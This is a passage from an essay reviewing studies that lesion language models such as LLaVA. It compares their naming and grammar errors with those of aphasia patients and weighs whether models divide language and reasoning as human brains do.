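In a later study, Yang and colleagues treated LLaVA's lack of a stage for assembling sounds as if it were a lesion. The model's errors of meaning tended to occur on the same pictures as the patients', but two kinds of error that the researchers attribute to assembling sounds did not. They took this as evidence that people have a separate stage for sounds. Earlier computer models were poor tests of whether people have separate stages for words and sounds, because they had those stages built in. LLaVA has the advantage that nobody designed it to support a theory of naming.

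Six of the eight kinds of response, including correct answers, matched the patients picture by picture, but the contrast with the other two is weaker than it sounds. Errors of meaning matched and real words that sound like the right one did not, yet the margins of error for their correlations overlap (0.17 to 0.46 and −0.04 to 0.26). With the noise in layer 19, the correlation for sound-alike words rose from 0.11 to 0.27. Yang and colleagues accept correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 as a match when they test correct answers in four smaller models. But layer 19 gave the best result of 40 layers, so the rise may be partly luck.

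The premise is also in doubt. In the earlier study, the damaged LLaVA readily produced invented words that sounded like the right one. It produced few real words that did, which that paper attributes to trouble retrieving words by their sound, "rather than an absence of phonemic structure". English spelling is a fairly good guide to pronunciation, so a model trained on text could learn something about sounds without a separate stage for processing them. In the later study, Yang and colleagues accept that spelling and sound overlap, but argue that this overlap does not amount to assembling sounds.

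A more serious problem comes from the paper's explanation of why the model matched the patients in producing invented words that resemble the right one. The paper suggests that some pictures are hard for both people and the model, which fail on them for different reasons. If so, general difficulty could also explain why the errors of meaning match, and that match would no longer show that the model chooses words as people do. Leaving aside failures to answer, the patients' most common error on any picture was never the same as the model's.

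Yang and colleagues propose a better test: adding a stage trained on speech to see whether the sound-alike errors then begin to match. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025), Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues have already taught small networks to repeat 30,000 English words as sequences of sounds and then removed neurons. The damaged networks reproduced several known human effects but not others. But these networks can't name pictures, so nobody has yet run the test Yang and colleagues propose.

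### Where the divisions agree

The best evidence that damaged models resemble damaged brains concerns the larger division between language and reasoning. When Han and colleagues disrupted the neurons most important for a language task, accuracy fell by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on other kinds of tasks. When they disrupted the neurons most important for a physical reasoning task, accuracy fell by 16.0% on other physical reasoning tasks and by 4.1% on other kinds of tasks. Models with language lesions made grammatical mistakes but largely kept their ability to reason, while those with physical reasoning lesions reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences. This is a double dissociation between copies of a single model, and the copies with language lesions resemble the aphasia patients who could still reason.

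People and models therefore seem to separate language from reasoning in a similar way, but there is no good evidence that models divide language itself as people do. Human aphasia types are an imperfect standard, because patients with the same diagnosis can differ widely. Mixture-of-experts models could also be closer to us. Wang and colleagues found a clearer separation in one such model, OLMoE, but neither Roll and colleagues nor *Language Impairment as a Lens* tested a model of that type.

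Even if models do divide language differently from people, they may not be a different cognitive kind. Han and colleagues note that some people process language mainly on the right side of the brain, with no apparent impairment, and that people who lose an entire hemisphere early in life can develop close to normally. Nobody thinks that these people have a different kind of mind. But their brains may only have put the same functions in different places, whereas the symptoms in damaged models suggest that models differ from people in which functions depend on each other.

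Because of that difference, leaving out the small grammatical words seems to predict a damaged model's other symptoms much less well than it predicts a patient's. Yet what Roll and colleagues learned from one family of models largely held for the other two, presumably because all three have the same basic design. A cognitive kind is supposed to allow this sort of generalization, so the result is some evidence that small language models form a kind of their own in how their language breaks down.

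Even if language models break down differently from brains, they could process language much as we do when they are intact. Two houses can have the same appliances but different wiring, so that a blown fuse stops the oven and the lights in one house, and the oven and the heating in the other. We can learn from the blown fuse how the rooms are wired, but very little about how the ovens work.
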